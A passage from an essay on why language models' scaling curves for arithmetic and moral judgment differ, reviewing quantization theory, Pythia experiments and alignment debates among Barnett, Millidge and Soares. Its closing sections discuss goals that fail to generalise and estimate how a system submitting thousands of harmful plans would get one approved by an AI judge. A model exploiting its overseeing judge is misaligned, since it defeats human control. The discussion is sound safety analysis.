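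They also assume that the frequency of use follows a power law. If we rank the quanta from most to least used, the one at rank k helps with a share of predictions

pₖ ∝ k^−(α+1)

where α is a positive constant. Suppose each quantum lowers the loss by the same amount wherever it applies. After a network has learned n quanta, the loss it could still remove is proportional to the combined frequency of the missing ones, which works out as approximately

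remaining loss ∝ n^−α

With α = 1, the most useful quantum helps with 61% of predictions, the second with 15% and the third with 7%. A network with one quantum still has 39% of its removable loss, compared with 5.8% for ten quanta and 0.6% for a hundred. On logarithmic axes these losses lie close to a straight line, even though a network learns each quantum all at once.

If each quantum uses the same number of parameters, the number learned grows in proportion to model size, so the loss is a power law in size with the same exponent α. To account for the amount of training text, Michaud and colleagues suppose that a network needs some minimum number of examples to learn a quantum. A quantum that is ten times rarer then needs ten times as much text.

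Michaud and colleagues tested whether a network could behave this way by building a task out of 500 subtasks. Each input contained 100 random bits and a marker for one subtask, and the network had to predict whether the sum of the three bits assigned to that subtask was odd or even. Subtask 7, for example, might use bits 4, 31 and 88. The subtasks' frequencies followed a power law with α = 0.4, which made the most common subtask about 6,000 times as frequent as the rarest.

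In one experiment, researchers trained simple networks with one hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons. On each subtask, networks failed below roughly a certain size and succeeded above it, and they learned the subtasks approximately from most to least frequent. Average loss fell smoothly because it combined 500 separate drops. The results were noisier across model sizes than across amounts of data, possibly because a network's random starting values affected which subtasks it learned.

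The details didn't all match the theory. The theory predicted that a subtask ten times rarer would take ten times as many training steps, but it took about 6.5 times as many. Loss also fell faster during training than predicted, with an exponent of about 0.45 instead of 0.29. Because the researchers designed the task to have separate units with power-law frequencies, it shows only that such units can produce a smooth total loss curve.

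### Looking for units in language models

Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of the Pythia models on about 10 million tokens of real text. The models range from 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, not counting those that only convert tokens to and from numbers. Across the six smallest models, the average loss followed a power law with an exponent of 0.083, so a tenfold increase in size lowered the loss by about 17%. The largest model didn't fit the trend, and they excluded it.

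Michaud and colleagues then plotted the loss on individual tokens against model size. On a few tokens the loss dropped at one particular size, but more often it fell at several sizes. Borrowing terms from genetics, they call a prediction monogenic if it depends on a single quantum and polygenic if many quanta contribute. On this reading, most tokens are polygenic. A task would improve smoothly if its quanta were far apart in the ranking, and suddenly if it needed only one quantum or several of similar rank. On this account, the thresholds are spread out because some quanta are used more often than others.

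The shape of the curve also depends on whether the quanta help separately or only in combination. Suppose a family of models learns five quanta at the sizes below. On one task, each quantum makes a fifth of the questions answerable, while on another, every question needs all five.

| Parameters | Quanta learned | Each quantum solves a fifth of the questions | Every question needs all five |
|---|---|---|---|
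| 0.1 billion | 1 | 20% | 0% |
| 0.3 billion | 2 | 40% | 0% |
| 1 billion | 3 | 60% | 0% |
| 3 billion | 4 | 80% | 0% |
| 10 billion | 5 | 100% | 100% |

Models can master two tasks at the same size and from the same parts but improve on them differently along the way. Scores can rise suddenly if every question needs all the parts, and more gradually if each question needs only one. Long addition is probably closer to the first kind, since a model has to line up the digits, add each column and carry. Many moral questions are probably closer to the second, because a model that recognizes cruelty but not broken promises will still get the questions about cruelty right. This would make moral curves smoother than arithmetic ones without making morality any easier to master.

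The direct evidence for quanta in language models is thin. Michaud and colleagues looked for them by taking 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently and grouping those for which training would push the model's parameters in similar directions. Many of the groups made sense, including one for continuing a sequence of numbers. If group size reflects frequency of use, the sizes should fall off with an exponent of about −1.08. The measured exponent was −1.24, which they consider consistent because they put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more. On the artificial task, where the true exponent was −1.4, the same method gave about −1.1, so it can't distinguish the theory's prediction from many other values.

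Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns comes in discrete units. They accept that it might be simpler to describe learning as a smooth process. They add that a sharp drop on one token could be noise, since they had only one model of each size. In the addition experiments with 200 random seeds, runs of the same size either found a procedure or didn't. These results fit the idea of discrete units better than the Pythia curves do, but they cover only one skill.

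Units may not be necessary to explain sudden learning either. Gokhale (2023), in *The Semantic Landscape Paradigm for Neural Networks*, describes training as movement between possible internal algorithms, some much better than others. The measure of how bad an algorithm is, its fallibility F, adds up over all possible inputs the mismatch between its answers and the true ones. The typical wait before a network moves from algorithm i to algorithm j is

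wait ∝ exp(β(Fⱼ − Fᵢ))

with β a constant. If a network has to pass through a worse algorithm to reach a better one, it may be stuck for a long time. With β = 1, a barrier of height 2 multiplies the wait by about 7, and a barrier of height 4 by about 55. Larger networks can form more algorithms, and Gokhale links sudden improvement with scale to percolation, the point at which scattered connections join into a path across a whole network.

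Gokhale proposes that networks are most likely to show delayed, sudden learning during training when a task has a few correct methods among many bad ones. Arithmetic fits that description. Moral questions may have many roughly correct rules of thumb, which could let a network improve in small steps. The proposal is theoretical, and Gokhale did not test it on moral questions.

### Steps and frequency

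One simpler explanation for why the curves for arithmetic and moral judgment might differ in position, and not only in steepness, is the idea from Wei and colleagues that a model needs at least about as many layers as a problem has sequential steps. In 4,568 + 5,432 = 10,000, for example, a carry runs through every column, so a model that writes the answer from left to right has to work out the last column before it can write the first digit. If developers widen their models in proportion to depth, the number of parameters grows as the cube of the number of layers, so a problem with twice as many steps needs a model about eight times as large.

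The counting experiments by Zhao and colleagues support this, since extra width didn't make up for missing depth. Chain-of-thought prompting also fits the explanation, because each written token gives the model another pass through all its layers. But the explanation doesn't fully separate arithmetic from social and moral tasks. Comparing two short numbers takes few steps, while a question like "Where does Ana think Ben will look for the keys?" adds a step for each person whose beliefs the model has to follow.

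The other explanation is frequency. Michaud and colleagues suggest forecasting when a skill will appear by estimating how often it would help a model predict its training text. Under their assumptions, and with the exponent of 0.083 from Pythia, a skill used a tenth as often would need a model about eight times as large. The main experimental support is the study in which models failed to learn invented biographies that appeared too rarely in the training text.

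Two-digit addition has 8,100 possible ordered pairs of numbers, and four-digit addition has 81 million. If both kinds of sum were equally common in a body of text, each particular two-digit sum would appear, on average, 10,000 times as often as each four-digit sum. A model can therefore score well on short sums by memorizing them, but it has to learn a general method for longer ones. Wei and colleagues similarly suggest that a model may need enough parameters to store the facts to do well on tests of world knowledge.

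In the experiment with 500 subtasks, all the subtasks were equally complex, since each asked for the parity of three bits. Some still required much larger networks than others, purely because they appeared less often. Anyone who saw only the curves, without the frequencies, might have concluded that the subtasks learned late were harder concepts.

### Does early and gradual mean simple?

Beren Millidge's *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* combines two ideas that this experiment separates, that values are simple and that text about them is plentiful. If small models do well on moral questions, either could be the reason. The difference matters in unusual situations, because a simple rule should carry over to cases that nobody has written about, whereas familiarity might not. For example, a model's training text could say "stealing is wrong" in a thousand forms but contain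 almost nothing about who owns the eggs that a neighbor's hen lays in someone's garden.

In the quantization model, a skill's frequency is how often it improves a prediction, which is also different from how often people discuss the subject. Even when an argument about euthanasia contains many moral words, a model may improve its predictions mainly by knowing which phrases each side uses.

None of Millidge's other reasons depends on a scaling curve. He notes that the models that score outputs are small and that judging is easier than doing. He also points out that a system unsure whether an outcome is good can assume it is bad, while a system that has to achieve something can't avoid uncertainty so easily. He adds that young children know what they want long before they can get it.

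The scoring model is often a small layer on top of a large model, which is good evidence that the large model already represents something like human approval in a form that is easy to read out. This doesn't show that approval is simple, because the large model does most of the computation. The point about children is weaker, because a child knows its own wants directly, while a model has to learn those of other people.

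The contrast between judging and doing matters more for the curves because it is built into many of the tests. Arithmetic tests often ask a model to produce a sum, while moral tests usually ask it to judge a case someone else has described. A fairer comparison with "Is it acceptable to read your sister's diary?" would be "Is 4,512 + 3,284 = 7,796 correct?" The moral counterpart of producing a sum might be drafting a will that treats four quarreling children fairly. Checking a sum takes about as much work as doing it, so judging would have a larger advantage over doing in the moral case. Some of the apparent ease of moral judgment may therefore come from judging being easier than doing in general.

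Training has changed as well as size. *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, from the Cosmos Institute, describes a project that began in 2019, when language models were so poor that aiming for even minimal moral competence "seemed hopeless". That changed with instruction-tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests. Experiments by Alizadeh and colleagues with untuned Llama models suggest one reason, since those models already contained more knowledge of everyday morality than their direct answers showed. If that holds generally, part of the improvement people noticed around the release of ChatGPT came from drawing out knowledge that models already had.

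Matthew Barnett's argument depends on where a model sits on the curve, not on how steep the curve is, so it is a sounder inference from scale. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, he writes that GPT-4 could tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an ordinary person, at least in text. Years earlier, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had seen a serious problem in specifying human values in a form a machine could use. Barnett concludes that they should think alignment somewhat easier than they once did.

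Barnett guesses that Rob Bensinger and his colleagues expected language understanding to arrive only just before AI reached human level in general, too late to help. He quotes Bensinger, whose mind the evidence did change, conceding that he and Eliezer Yudkowsky did not foresee such good language ability before AI could match people in general science. Barnett's argument is about the order in which abilities appear, so a sudden jump in GPT-4's moral judgment would have supported it as well as a slow climb.

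The order in which abilities appear is less favorable if we look at particular skills, since GPT-3 managed three-digit addition at a much smaller size than it managed Social IQa. But neither skill is dangerous, so this doesn't settle whether good judgment comes before dangerous ability.

### Does slow mean hard?

Takemoto interprets the evidence in the opposite way. Distance from human preferences falls slowly, by about 21% for each tenfold increase in model size. Takemoto concludes from this that moral judgment is a "particularly challenging emergent capability" and that there may be basic computational limits on acquiring human-like moral intuitions. This conclusion depends on how one interprets the distance measure.

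By the same standard, predicting ordinary text would be even harder. Average loss in the Pythia models fell by about 17% for each tenfold increase in size, and the exponent of 0.076 from an earlier study cited by Michaud and colleagues gives about 16%. The comparison shows that an exponent of 0.10 is unremarkable, but it doesn't prove that moral judgment is easier than predicting text, because distance and loss are different quantities. Language models have gained many skills while their average loss fell this slowly, and an average over nine moral preferences could hide similar gains.

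If the distance has a floor that scale cannot lower, progress could look slower than it is. Suppose the distance falls from 0.90 to 0.71, a drop of 21%, but no amount of scale could bring it below 0.40, perhaps because developers train their models to ignore social status, which the human participants took into account. Then the removable part has fallen from 0.50 to 0.31, a drop of 38%. Takemoto's power law has no such floor. Michaud and colleagues include one in their theory by treating some of the loss as impossible to remove.

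Takemoto's practical advice holds despite these objections. Slow progress is a good reason to try other methods, whatever its cause, and Takemoto suggests extended reasoning, especially where computing power is limited. This advice doesn't depend on the claim that moral judgment is intrinsically hard, which nine preferences about car accidents couldn't establish for moral judgment as a whole.

### From judging to acting

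All the moral curves plot models' answers about cases. Nate Soares, one of the MIRI researchers Barnett addresses, argues in *A central AI alignment problem* that such results have little to do with the main difficulty. He expects that an AI system's abilities will at some point start to extend far beyond its training, but that the good behavior its developers trained into it will not.

His main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favored apes that passed on their genes, which led to hunger and sexual desire. Humans eventually became clever enough to understand genes, but they didn't start to care about spreading them, and they invented contraception.

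Soares imagines a company that trains a system on many moral dilemmas, finds that it learns the right answers as easily as it learns anything else, and concludes that alignment was easy. He considers this result "not much evidence either way". He writes that chimpanzees follow human cues more readily than squirrels do, but that this gives no reason to think a more intelligent chimpanzee would be more likely than a more intelligent squirrel to give up its hunger once it understood evolution.

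He explains the difference by saying that many kinds of training teach the same lessons about thinking accurately, much as all kinds of counting obey the same arithmetic. Those lessons don't determine what the system is trying to achieve, and nothing comparable pulls its aims toward ours. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* similarly argues that training favors simple solutions, and that this helps a model that acts intelligently in training to keep doing so elsewhere, but helps less with acting on human values.

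If Soares is right, high moral scores shouldn't reassure anyone, but low scores shouldn't count in his favor either. He says he would reconsider if researchers came to understand intelligence better, or perhaps if systems passed certain thresholds of ability without the failure he expects. His evidence is a set of analogies and a forecast about future systems. He accepts that people have a better chance than natural selection did, because they can foresee problems and adjust how they train systems.

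Barnett agrees that knowing what people value is different from caring about it, and he doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares. But he makes two points that the evolution analogy doesn't answer. Developers can ask a model for its judgments and use the answers, which requires more than the model containing the knowledge. Current models also usually do what their users mean, which is a kind of conduct. *Alignment is proven tractable*, another optimistic post, makes a similar distinction. It argues that the problem is tractable, though not solved, because models can now follow the spirit of a request to some extent.

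Average scores can hide a problem when a model's judgments are used to control another system. Suppose a judge wrongly approves one harmful plan in 1,000. Its accuracy on harmful plans is 99.9%, and a person who submits one such plan will almost certainly fail. But a system that submits up to 5,000 different harmful plans has about a 99.3% chance of getting at least one approved, if the judge's errors are independent. As a caveat to his own argument, Millidge warns that a system that optimizes directly against the model that scores it may find that model's mistakes, particularly if the scoring model is much weaker. Even if a scaling curve of average accuracy approaches 100%, it doesn't show how many such mistakes remain.

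People also disagree about whether training corrects goals as reliably as it corrects beliefs. In the discussion of Barnett's post under the heading *Why would we expect the first thing to be so hard*, one side holds that reality "bites back" against false beliefs but not against wrong preferences, and a reply objects that this is true only in some circumstances. The objection has some force, since developers can penalize bad conduct whenever they notice it. But next-token prediction, which produces most of a model's moral knowledge, penalizes only wrong predictions about text, so the model has to learn to predict what both kind and cruel people would say.

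Researchers can test whether text about good behavior changes how a model acts by training the model on more of it. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes an experiment that trained a model on either aligned or misaligned documents. The documents changed the model's results on tests that resembled the training material. The difference shrank as the tests became less similar, and on realistic chat and agent tests (in which a model carries out tasks) the two kinds of document led to about the same scores. OpenAI calls these early negative results for one model and remains hopeful about other versions of the method. Still, they are a reason to doubt that plentiful writing about values, which may well explain why models judge moral cases early, will also determine how the models behave.
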